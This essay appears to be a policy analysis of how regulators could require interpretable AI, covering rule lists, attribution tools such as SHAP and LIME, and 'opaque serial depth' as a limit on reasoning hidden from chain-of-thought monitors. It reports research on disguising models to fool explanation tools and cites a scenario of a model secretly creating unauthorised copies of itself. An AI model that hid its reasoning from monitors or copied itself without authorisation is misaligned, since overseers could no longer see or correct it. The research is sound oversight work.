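
With λ set at 0.01, each additional rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. The number of possible lists is enormous, but mathematical shortcuts let the program discard most of them without evaluating them. It solved the Broward County problem in under a minute and proved that no rule list of the permitted kind scored better. A regulator could ask for such a proof, but it would not cover other kinds of interpretable model. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) explains that computers can list the whole Rashomon set only for fairly simple classes of model.

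A regulator also cannot name one interpretable method for every applicant to try. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 such methods on 216 datasets. Additive models and short learned formulas usually did best at predicting quantities, but there was no stable ranking for sorting cases into classes, which covers most decisions to approve or refuse. Methods that search for the smallest models also took much longer to train.

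Rudin also offers a weaker rule that would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. A regulator could enforce this more easily because it would not have to decide whether an undiscovered interpretable model exists. It could check whether the applicant had tried several suitable methods and tuned them properly. European bank supervisors already require something similar when they ask banks to justify added complexity.

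### Whether readers understand it

People may still misread a model that experts call interpretable. Koike argues that the curves and contour maps in popular additive models are often so irregular that practitioners cannot interpret them or compare them with what they know. His alternative restricts each term to a single smooth hill or valley over two inputs. With 15 such terms, the typical error in predicting bicycle rentals was 66, compared with 49 for the less restricted model and 100 for a model without paired inputs.

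There is no standard way to measure understanding. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes surveys in which people answered multiple-choice questions about what a formula would produce. These surveys measure whether people can simulate a model, but a reviewer also needs to know whether people would notice a mistake in it.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), participants used models that predicted New York apartment prices. Those who saw a simple model with its workings displayed were better at predicting its output. However, they were no more likely to follow the model when that was wise, and they were worse at spotting its large errors, possibly because the extra detail distracted them. Most participants were not professionals, so the result may not apply to trained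 validators. It suggests that a regulator should test whether the intended readers understand a model, and plant some errors for them to find.

### A test with a verdict

*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) proposes a test that a regulator could apply. The applicant divides the model's calculation into parts and annotates each part with a claim about what it does and evidence for that claim. The evidence may be a mathematical derivation or an experiment, such as removing the part and observing the change. Further annotations must explain how the parts combine. A model passes if valid annotations cover every part and every combination, up to the whole model, in terms the intended audience understands.

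Merry and colleagues apply the test to PREDICT, which about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate the risk of heart disease and stroke over five years. Researchers derived it from the records of 401,752 patients. It uses 12 inputs, including age, smoking and blood pressure, and three interactions between them. The risk is

1 − S^exp(η)

S is the chance that a reference patient gets through five years without such an event, and η is a weighted sum of the actual patient's differences from the reference patient. For men, S is 0.9748, so the reference risk is 2.5%. The annotation for smoking gives a hazard ratio of 1.66 for men who currently smoke, so their event rate is 66% higher and the risk rises to 4.1%. Diabetes at average age has a hazard ratio of 1.75, and a man who smokes and has diabetes has a risk of 7.1%.

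Combinations need their own annotation because the ratios multiply. Separately, the two factors raise the event rate by 66% and 75%, but together they raise it by about 190%, rather than the 141% that adding them would give. Merry and colleagues wrote 12 annotations for the inputs, four for clinical groupings such as treatments, and one for the whole model, and concluded that PREDICT passes.

However, one annotation wrongly puts the extra risk for former smokers at 15–25%. The hazard ratios printed beneath it are 1.09 for women and 1.08 for men, or 8–9%. An AI tool drafted the explanation, and the researchers spent about two hours refining it before a close review. Every annotation must be valid, so the explanation fails until someone corrects that line. The mistake was easy to find because the format puts each claim next to its evidence, but a regulator would still have to check that evidence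 and not just confirm that every box was filled in.

Merry and colleagues suggest that a regulator approve a model that meets the criterion, and reject a model that does not or limit it to research. This is stricter than their theory supports, because they present the criterion as sufficient for explainability but not necessary. A model that fails it might still be explainable. A regulator could reasonably put the burden of proof on the applicant, but it should treat a failure only as a lack of proof that the model is explainable.

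Even after a model passes, a regulator would still need evidence that its predictions are accurate and suitable for the decision before approving it. An annotation can accurately describe how a model works even when the model is wrong about the world. For example, PREDICT's annotation explains that the model gives patients on blood-pressure drugs a higher risk because doctors prescribe the drugs to people already in danger, but this doesn't show whether the predicted risks are accurate.

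### The cost of explaining larger models

The test also helps show why size matters. Annotating each input in a linear model with 10,000 inputs would be tedious but straightforward. But explaining their combination as "all 10,000 effects add up" would be accurate and almost useless to a reader. Merry and colleagues think such a model could pass only if its inputs fell into meaningful groups.

One argument against densely connected neural networks is that they fail because nobody can find the meaningful parts. Even a tiny network with four inputs and two layers of 16 units has 336 connections, and therefore about 10^101 possible subsets of connections. But a large number of candidates does not prove that a search must be slow. The number of possible rule lists is also astronomical, yet CORELS finds the best one without examining them all.

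Complexity theory, which studies how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, provides better evidence. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compared decision trees, linear models and neural networks with yes-or-no inputs. One question was how few inputs must change to reverse a decision. A computer can always answer this efficiently for trees and linear models, but for neural networks the problem is NP-complete, meaning every known method can take exponentially longer as the network grows.

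Another way to explain a decision is to find the smallest set of facts that guarantees it. Suppose a scorecard gives 4 points for a steady job, 3 for no missed payments, 1 for savings and 1 for owning a home, and approves anyone with at least 6. For an applicant with all four, the job and payment record guarantee approval whatever the other answers are. A computer can find such a set quickly for any linear model by taking the most influential facts first. The problem is NP-complete for decision trees and harder still for neural networks. The result for trees is surprising because people usually treat the path through a tree as the explanation for its decision. The path does guarantee the decision, but it may include many questions that made no difference.

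So the ranking of models depends partly on what the reviewer wants to know. The results describe how fast the computation grows in the worst case, so they don't mean that every neural network is hard to explain. A network with ten yes-or-no inputs has only 1,024 possible cases, and a computer can try them all. With 300 inputs there are about 10^90, too many to try. Even a quick computation may produce an explanation too long to read, such as one made up of 4,000 small facts. A sensible limit would therefore cover both the type of model and its size.

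### Whether language models could qualify

A large language model is far too large for a person to simulate. Reading a model's 8 billion weights at one per second would take about 250 years. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, argue that developers should instead build models from separate modules with few connections, and with records that let an auditor trace a decision. They acknowledge that these constraints reduce a model's capacity but report no experiments measuring how much.

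OpenAI has tried one version of this idea. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each unit therefore had few connections, which made it easier to tell what the unit did. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers then removed as much of the model as they could without spoiling its performance. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability.

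In one task, the model had to close a quotation with the same mark that opened it, single or double. One unit detected quotation marks and another distinguished the two types. A later attention step found the opening mark and copied its type to the end. The researchers checked such accounts by disabling parts of the model. The circuit could still do the task when they disabled everything else, and the model failed when they disabled the circuit.

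These are the kind of annotations Merry and colleagues want, but they cover a few simple tasks and leave most of the model unexplained. Sparse models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. Larger sparse models had a better trade-off between ability and interpretability, but the researchers could not go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights and keep the circuits understandable. Leading language models have many thousands of times more weights.

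Other developers make only the last step readable, which sacrifices much less accuracy. Rudin describes image classifiers that identify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as a typical sparrow's head. These classifiers were about as accurate as the networks they were based on. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) changes the final layer of a tabular model so that each prediction is a weighted average of known cases. The modified model performed on par with existing models across 55 datasets.

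Guide Labs, an American start-up, applied a similar idea to language in Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-weight model released in February 2026. Before the model chooses a token, it expresses its internal state largely in terms of about 34,000 concepts that people have named and about 100,000 that it learned by itself. People can see exactly how much each concept contributed to the choice. The company reported results comparable to those of models trained on two to seven times as much text, so the loss of performance appears modest.

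In all of these designs, a large network still determines how similar two cases are or which concepts apply. A reviewer could see that the concept "medical advice" contributed to a word, but not how the network identified that concept as relevant. Steerling-8B also has a remainder that no concept accounts for. A regulator that required full coverage by concepts would have to reject Steerling-8B, along with every leading language model.

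The criterion could still apply to some decisions that involve a language model. A lender could use one to extract an applicant's income and missed payments from documents, then decide with a short scorecard. The applicant could check those facts and work out the score by hand, even though nobody could fully explain how the language model read the documents. This works only where people can list in advance which facts matter, which is rarely possible for the open-ended work chatbots do.

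## Accepting explanations produced after training

A governing body could set a weaker criterion and approve any model whose outputs a separate method can explain. A bank could then keep its thousand decision trees or its neural network if it also supplied post-hoc explanations, which another program produces after training. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that international guidance for insurance supervisors includes a version of this rule, under which an insurer could deploy a complex system only together with such a tool. Developers would give up no accuracy. But some of these tools work on any model, so a rule that required only an explanation would exclude almost no models.

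### How the tools divide up a prediction

The most popular tools produce feature attributions, which give each input a share of the credit for an output. Many use Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

Suppose that, compared with an average applicant's credit score, one applicant's income alone adds 10 points and their payment history alone adds 30, but the two together add 60. The extra 20 points come from the combination, so somebody has to decide how to split them. The Shapley method adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes:

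- With income first, income adds 10 and history then adds 50.
- With history first, history adds 30 and income then adds 30.

Income gets the average of 10 and 30, which is 20. History gets the average of 50 and 30, which is 40. In general, the credit for input i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, v(S) is the score when the model has only the inputs in the set S, and the sum runs over every set that leaves out i. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists four properties, and only this method has all four. The credits add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. Inputs that have the same effect get the same credit, and an input that never affects the output gets none. If two models are added together, each input's credit is the sum of its credits in the two models.

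With 20 inputs there are about a million sets to try, so the popular tool SHAP usually estimates the values from a sample of them. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP fills each gap with values from other people's records. Another tool, LIME, runs the model on many slightly altered copies of the applicant's record. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results and gives the formula's weights as the explanation.

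### Two designs can get the same explanation

SHAP and LIME, in their general forms, work only by feeding inputs to a model and recording its outputs. If a six-line scorecard and a large neural network gave every possible applicant the same score, their explanations would be the same, apart from sampling error, even though people can read only the scorecard. A reviewer therefore cannot use these explanations to judge which architecture is easier to understand.

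Many researchers consider this a virtue. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call it implementation invariance and argue that every attribution method should have it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that without it, the attribution values may carry information about the architecture. Excluding that information makes sense for a refused borrower, who wants to know what counted against them and not how the bank's model is built, but an architecture reviewer needs it.

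Other methods work back through the model's layers to compute gradients. A gradient measures how much the output would change if an input changed very slightly. Because this describes the model's behaviour, two networks that behave identically have identical gradients, even if their layers differ. The same is true of Integrated Gradients, the method Sundararajan and colleagues propose, which adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one.

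Some methods produce results that depend on the network's design. Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map over an image, uses values from a late internal layer. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass credit back through the network using their own rules. The results of these methods can differ between two networks that behave identically. However, a difference may come from the method's rules, and it does not show a reviewer which network people could understand better.

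### Disagreement between methods

Even well-founded methods can disagree about how much each input contributed to a model's output. Suppose a bank sets a credit limit at the lower of two figures, €1,000 based on income and €3,000 based on savings. With a baseline of zero for both figures, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole €1,000 to income, while the Shapley method attributes €500 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use the same numbers in an abstract example, call the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective. An applicant who wants a higher limit needs the Integrated Gradients answer, because more savings would not raise it. The Shapley answer reflects that the limit would have been zero without any savings.

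In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled two explanations of a refused loan. Bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one and against it in the other.

They then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position. Agreement was much better when LIME and SHAP ranked whole regions of photographs, with a correlation of 0.90 between their rankings.

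Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In about a third of the answers, participants cited a method's theory or how recently it came out. In another third, they preferred the explanation that fitted their intuition. A reviewer who chose explanations by intuition would tend to approve models that seemed to confirm their existing beliefs.

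*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that the methods often disagree because they measure different things. A gradient measures the effect of tiny changes near one applicant, while SHAP compares that applicant with other people, so their rankings need not match. The paper recommends checking that two methods explain the same output and use the same baseline (the point of comparison) before calling either unstable.

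This accounts for some of the disagreement but probably not all of it. *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) applied two SHAP programs to the same neural network, and the programs' rankings had a correlation of only 0.49. Results were much more stable for a model made of decision trees, where SHAP can calculate exact values. A regulator could reasonably ask for exact values wherever the type of model allows them.

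Requiring two explanation methods to agree is of limited use. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train a model so that its explanations agree more. After such training, the methods could agree because the developer rewarded agreement, even if both were wrong.

### When the applicant chooses the explanation

Changing only the baseline can produce completely different explanations that are all correct. Suppose a model adds 2 points for every €1,000 of income, and an applicant earns €40,000. Compared with an average income of €30,000, the applicant's income adds 20 points. If the bank compares the applicant only with successful borrowers, who earn €50,000 on average, the same income subtracts 20 points. Against a baseline of €40,000, it contributes nothing. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) also describes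 this last effect in neural networks.

A bank defending a refusal has less reason to choose the most informative baseline than a developer looking for faults in its own model. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that whoever provides the explanation can pick the method and settings that suit them, and an outsider could not tell. They conclude that these tools are unsuitable for meeting legal duties to explain, where the two sides usually have opposing interests.

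A dishonest developer could go further and disguise a model to fool explanation tools. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) used data on defendants, crime rates and German loans to build models that made decisions purely by race or sex. They disguised the models so that standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not flag race or sex as important, although the models still discriminated on real cases. Simply comparing the decisions for each group would have exposed these models. *SHLIME* (2025) is among the later attempts to make the tools resist such disguises.

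Bordt and colleagues similarly argue that an audit can at best check whether an explanation is consistent with the model's decisions, and that an examiner with enough access to do that could usually test the decisions directly. They argue that a regulator unwilling to leave the developer any discretion should forbid black boxes and require inherently interpretable or otherwise constrained models.

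### An explanation that does no better than guessing

Even an honest developer may be unable to use these tools to answer a simple question, such as whether earning more would raise an applicant's score. Suppose a model scores people on income alone, and gives 50 at the baseline income of €20,000 and 70 to an applicant who earns €40,000. Both SHAP and Integrated Gradients credit income with 20 points, because the credits have to add up to the difference between the two scores. They give this same explanation whether the score rises steadily with income, so that earning more would help the applicant, or climbs to 80 at €35,000 and then falls, so that earning more would hurt.

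Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem is general. Their theorem covers any method whose credits add up in this way and which treats an input separately when it does not interact with the others. Suppose a reviewer uses the credits to decide whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

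Sensitivity is the reviewer's worst-case chance of being right about a model whose output falls, and specificity is the same chance for a model whose output rises. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so the explanation doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will do better than chance.

The theorem applies to models that can take a wide range of shapes, such as neural networks, but not to linear models, where the methods work well. Networks trained on real data could still be easier to explain than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested this. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and compared what the explanations implied with what happened when they varied the inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to chance.

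One recommended approach is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model repeatedly to find out. For example, a reviewer may suspect that a network relies on a watermark on an X-ray. Suppose the watermark covers ten pixels, and the network's output never changes faster than its inputs. About 20,000 runs would show, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, whether changing those pixels by 5% moves the output by more than 1%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this works for a few suspect inputs but not for a whole image.

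### Heat maps that ignore the model

Explanations of image models are usually saliency maps, which are heat maps that highlight the pixels a method scores as important. A map that highlights the bird in a photograph can look convincing without reflecting how the model works, because an outline of the bird drawn without any model would also look convincing.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. In one test they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and drew the map again. In the other they trained the network on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. A useful map should change in both tests. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation failed. Its maps stayed almost the same however much of the network they randomised,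 and resembled the output of a program that only traces edges.

The first test takes little computation because it needs only a scrambled copy of the model, while the second requires training a new network on the shuffled labels. A regulator could reasonably ask for the first, but it would be a poor universal standard for approval. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result partly reflects the task the researchers chose, and describes tasks on which guided backpropagation does as well as the plain gradient. Passing also shows only that the map depends on the model in some way, not that it highlights the right pixels.

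### Three networks, two rankings

In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (July 2026), Elangovan and Ting trained three well-known image networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, such as pneumonia and tuberculosis. All three networks reached accuracy between 94% and 97%.

Training adjusted only the final layer in the first stage and the whole network in the second. At both stages, the researchers drew heat maps for each X-ray with two related methods, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++. For each method, they measured the overlap between the maps from the two stages, which is the area highlighted in both maps divided by the area highlighted in either. They used only the 2,430 images that every network classified correctly both times, so the maps could not have changed because a network had corrected a mistake.

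| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | −1.3% |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | −17.3% |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | −26.2% |

A regulator who received only the LayerCAM results would conclude that InceptionV3 had the steadiest explanations, while one who received only the Grad-CAM++ results would choose DenseNet201. A developer could run both methods and submit whichever results made its model look better. The choice of method matters even more for some patients, as InceptionV3's overlap on COVID-19 cases fell from 0.720 to 0.404 when the method changed.

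The change of order at the top is less certain than InceptionV3's large drop. The paper's appendix gives somewhat different figures, with changes of 2.0% for DenseNet201 and 21.2% for InceptionV3. It also puts InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM at only 0.019, whereas the main results imply 0.078. A stable map may also be wrong both times, and a map may change because it correctly reflects that the network learned to use different evidence.

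Elangovan and Ting want regulators to make applicants name the explanation method and validate it again if they change it. That would take little work and prevent some of the selective reporting. They also suggest preferring architectures such as DenseNet201, whose scores hold up across methods. Their evidence comes from three networks and two similar methods, which is not enough to justify refusing an architecture, but a regulator could ask for results from several different methods. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also think one method may not be enough for a complex model.

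### Good enough for a stated purpose

An explanation can be wrong about much of a model and still serve one purpose well. Heat maps, for example, might help an engineer notice that a network is using the hospital's label in the corner of a scan, even if they could never guide a loan applicant. On this view, a regulator should test whether a model's explanations serve a stated purpose, rather than ask whether the model is explainable in general.

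Suppose a bank claims that refused applicants can get a loan by making the changes listed in its explanations. A reviewer could pick 1,000 refused applications, make the listed changes to each and run the model again. If the model now approves 930, the explanations work 93% of the time. The reviewer would also need a baseline, because advising everyone to pay off some debt might work 91% of the time, in which case the explanations would add very little. The bank would have to finalize its method and the baseline before seeing the applications, and the reviewer would have to set the pass mark before seeing the results.

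This test checks the advice, not the reason for the refusal. "You would have received the loan with €10,000 more income" may be true even if the model also penalised the applicant's address. To detect unlawful discrimination, the reviewer should test the decisions directly, for example by changing only the address.

Medical software needs a different test. Elangovan and Ting describe a framework by researchers affiliated with the FDA that assesses explanations on consistency (whether they remain stable when the input changes slightly), plausibility (whether they match known facts, where these exist), fidelity (whether they match how the model works), and usefulness (whether they improve clinicians' performance). To test usefulness, radiologists could read the same scans with and without heat maps, including scans the model gets wrong. If the maps made them more likely to accept the wrong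 answers, the tool would fail even if the maps looked plausible.

The test should also cover practical limits such as speed, because even an accurate explanation is useless if it arrives after the analyst has decided. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) examined eight versions of Shapley values for analysts who review risky cases, and left out some others partly because they were too slow for systems that must respond within milliseconds.

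Approval on these terms would cover the model, the explanation method, its settings and the use together, and a change to any of them could require a new test. A chatbot would be difficult to approve this way, partly because it has no single purpose to test against. Attribution can estimate how much each word of a question affected the next word of the answer, but a 500-word answer would need hundreds of these estimates, and none of them would describe the reasoning that connects the words.

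## Measuring how much reasoning an architecture can hide

A chatbot's chain of thought can show only the reasoning that the model writes down. Opaque serial depth measures how much reasoning an architecture lets a model do without writing it down. It is the length of the longest chain of computation the model can do without passing through a step that people can read. A reviewer could calculate it from the design alone, before the developer trains the model.

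### Why a transformer has to write down long reasoning

An ordinary transformer's calculation can be pictured as a grid, with a column for each token and a row for each layer. Information moves up a column from layer to layer, and attention carries it to the right, from earlier tokens to later ones. It never moves down within the grid, so it can return to the bottom row only through a token the model writes. What the model works out for one token at layer 40 can influence the next token only from layer 41 onwards. A prompt of 100,000 tokens makes the grid wider but no taller, so no path through it crosses more layers than the model has. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* puts the number of layers in leading models at about 100.

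A wide, shallow calculation is enough for some tasks. For example, a computer can add 1,024 numbers in ten rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the 512 results in pairs, and so on. Other tasks have no known shortcut like this, because each step needs the result of the one before. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that complexity theorists believe an ordinary computer can feasibly solve some problems that no shallow calculation of reasonable size can, such as planning a series of actions when their outcomes are uncertain.

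This matters for safety because many harmful schemes would need planning. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model secretly setting up unauthorised copies of itself inside the company that built it. The researchers, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expect that a shallow model would have to do some of that planning in its chain of thought, where a monitor could find it.

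### Designs that open another route

Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open looped transformer that Raschka describes, was released in July 2026. It runs its 22 layers twice for each token, which gives it 44 layers of computation with the weights of 22. ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 layers four times, for a total of 192. Looping saves memory, but each extra pass takes as much computation as new layers would. Raschka also cites an estimate that looped models need 6.8–18% less training computation to reach the same quality.

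Raschka doubts that looping hides much reasoning, because looped models still write a chain of thought and running 22 layers twice makes a path no longer than 44 ordinary layers. This argument is convincing for a model with two fixed loops, but some designs don't fix the number. One research model has eight layers and repeats the middle four. Whoever runs it can choose 8 loops or 64, so the same trained model can have a path of 36 layers or 260. A reviewer would therefore need to know both the design and the highest number of loops the developer will allow.

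Looping can also create a route down the grid. The paper that introduced this research model proposes letting different loops share the stored results that attention reads. An early loop on one token could then use what a late loop computed for the previous token. Sheffield and colleagues count this as a very large increase, because the unread path gets longer with every token even if each token gets only a few loops.

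Recurrent blocks, an older idea, keep a running summary that they update at each token, instead of looking back at all the earlier tokens. The summary is a list of numbers that nobody reads. A path can pass through one update after another, so it may be as long as the text.

In a continuous latent chain of thought, such as Meta's COCONUT, the model feeds its last layer's activations back into its first layer instead of a word. Each "thought" is a list of numbers, and producing it takes another pass through all the layers. The full-bandwidth transformer, published in August 2026, feeds back the activations together with an ordinary token. Such a model writes readable text at every step but also carries information forward in activations that nobody reads, so a reviewer cannot conclude that the model has to use its written chain of thought just because it produces one.

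Opaque memory works over longer periods. A model might store activations during one conversation and retrieve them in another, and what it stored could depend on any amount of earlier computation. Some experimental models also adjust their own weights while they answer a question. Sheffield and colleagues count those adjustments as part of the unread path, though they think this is debatable.

For text diffusion models such as DiffusionGemma, the length of the unread path depends on what passes between rounds of revision. If people can read all of it, the path restarts each round; otherwise, it runs through all the rounds.

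The table shows how the longest unread path grows in each design. L is the number of layers, S is the number of tokens in the text, and d is the width (how many numbers the model stores for each token). The logarithms appear because the model repeatedly adds up long lists, and adding n numbers in pairs takes about log₂ n rounds.

| Design | What carries unread results onward | Growth of the longest unread path |
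|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Nothing beyond a single pass | L × (log S + log d) |
| Looped transformer, k loops | Activations, from loop to loop | k × L × (log S + log d) |
| Recurrent blocks | A running summary, from token to token | (L + S) × log d |
| Continuous latent chain of thought, M thoughts | Activations used as the next input | M × L × (log S + log d) |
| Opaque memory | Stored activations | No limit in terms of L, S and d |
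| Text diffusion, readable drafts | Nothing beyond a single round | L × (log S + log d) |
| Text diffusion, unreadable drafts, R rounds | Numbers passed along with the draft | R × L × (log S + log d) |

Most of these formulas come from Brown-Cohen and colleagues. The one for looping follows Sheffield and colleagues, and the one for unreadable drafts simplifies a result by Engels and colleagues. The formulas leave out constant multipliers, so they show how depth grows but not its value for a particular model.

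### From a design to a number

To get an actual figure, Brown-Cohen and colleagues borrow a measure from complexity theory. They treat the model as a circuit, a wiring diagram made of very simple operations. Each operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. The depth of a circuit is the number of operations on its longest path. Different circuits can compute the same function f, so they define its depth using the shallowest one:

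Depth(f) = min over circuits C that compute f [ max over paths P in C ( length of P ) ]

Only circuits of a reasonable size count. Without that limit, one could replace any model with a lookup table of every possible input and its output, which would be shallow but too large to build.

The next step is to mark the points in the circuit that people can read. In an ordinary language model, these are the tokens. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth of any calculation that leads to a readable point from the readable points before it.

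Finding the shallowest circuit that computes a function is generally intractable, but the depth of any circuit that computes it is an upper bound on the minimum. The algorithm of Brown-Cohen and colleagues starts at a readable output and works backwards. At each operation, it adds that operation's depth to the depth of its deepest input, and it stops when it reaches something readable. Adding n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up.

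They work through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, for a depth of 2.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights, adds them in two rounds and applies the function, for a depth of 4.
- The output multiplies four numbers by weights and adds them in two rounds, for a depth of 3.

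The total depth is 9. The four units in a layer compute at the same time, so width adds little to it. Doubling both hidden layers to eight units would raise the depth only to 11, whereas adding a third hidden layer of four units would raise it to 13.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The smallest, with about 1 billion weights and 26 layers, has a depth of at most 4,490. The largest, with 27 billion weights and 62 layers, has a depth of at most 11,662. Longer texts raise the bound only slightly. For the smallest model it is 4,370 + 8 × log₂ S, where S is the length of the text, so doubling the length adds only eight steps.

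Checking such a calculation can take a person several hours, so the researchers published a calculator that produces a bound from a model's code in seconds. It overestimates the hand-calculated depth of the Gemma 3 models by about 28%, giving 5,728 for the smallest. This is mainly because it misses shortcuts, such as including a constant in a sum that the model is already computing.

An overestimate is the safer error for a reviewer. A low bound proves that a model is shallow, but a high one may only reflect how somebody wrote the code. High figures can therefore be hard to interpret, as the calculator's results for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, show. Brown-Cohen and colleagues got 4,096 for one such model and 11,268 for the ordinary Gemma 3 12B, and concluded that mixtures of experts are probably shallower. However, the mixture had 28 layers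 against Gemma's 48, and they measured it on much shorter texts. Engels and colleagues later ran the calculator on Gemma 4 and got the opposite order, with 21,235 for the 26-billion-weight mixture of experts and 13,750 for the larger ordinary model.

### Redwood's version

Sheffield and colleagues wanted a firmer rule for which steps count as readable. Their version, NLS depth, counts a step only if it is rooted in natural language, which they define by how the developer builds and trains the model.

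The model must first learn to imitate things that people understand, such as text, code, images or audio. The developer must not then add new kinds of output, such as COCONUT's lists of numbers or "abstract" chains of thought, in which a model reasons with extra tokens that have no meaning in any human language. The developer also must not change the model so that it treats its tokens as a different kind of data. Otherwise, a developer could convert activations into text and back at every step, and the text would only be a code for the activations.

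Written tokens also count as readable only if training does not work backwards through them. Developers normally train a network by working backwards from its errors and slightly adjusting the numbers at every layer. This process stops at each written token because the model has to choose one definite word at a time. If a developer let it continue, the tokens could gradually turn into whatever signals were most useful to the next layer.

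For an ordinary transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula, with each logarithm rounded up:

NLS depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

A design with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a maximum text length of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (4 × 13 + 2 × 17) = 5,160, where 13 and 17 are the base-2 logarithms of the width and text length. If the developer loops all the layers four times, the depth rises to 20,640. If the model instead takes 2,000 latent steps in a row without writing a readable token, the depth is about 10.3 million.

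Sheffield and colleagues found no open chain-of-thought model with an NLS depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. The looped design is therefore only a little deeper than the deepest open model they measured. OpenAI has said that the depth of its current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

Ordinary scaling raises depth slowly. In open models, depth has grown with roughly the fourth root of the number of weights used per token, so a model that uses 16 times as many is about twice as deep. If current trends in computing power continue, Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to rise by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. Looping a model's layers four times would quadruple its depth at once, equivalent to about seven years of growth at that rate.

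A governing body that wanted to stop long latent reasoning could therefore set its limit almost anywhere between the tens of thousands and the millions. Setting a limit for looped models would be harder, because no natural gap separates a heavily looped model from an ordinary deep one. A model that took only four latent steps between readable tokens would be as deep as one that looped four times.

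The limit would also have to specify which method to use, because figures from the two papers are not comparable. In the NLS calculation, a single operation can turn any two 32-bit numbers into a third, so it can multiply two activations by fixed weights, add the results and apply a function. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count that as three steps. For the same Gemma 3 model with 1 billion weights, NLS depth is at most 1,954, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues get 4,490. A developer could therefore more than halve its reported depth by switching to the NLS method. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that developers of secret models report depth as a multiple of a well-known open model's, calculating both the same way.

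### Depth that overstates the danger

The measure treats every operation on the longest path alike, even though some could not contain any reasoning. Each of the 61 layers in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, twice runs a procedure that repeatedly rescales a set of 16 numbers. Each run adds about 100 to the depth, for a total of about 12,200. The procedure does very little computation and has no learned weights, so the model could not have learned to use it for reasoning. Removing it would shorten the longest path by only 25%, because other long paths run parallel to it.

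Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their definition. They suggest that a developer could ask for an exception by disclosing how much computation such a step involves and how many learned weights it uses. That seems workable for DeepSeek's procedure, but a reviewer would have to do more than compare the reported figure with the limit.

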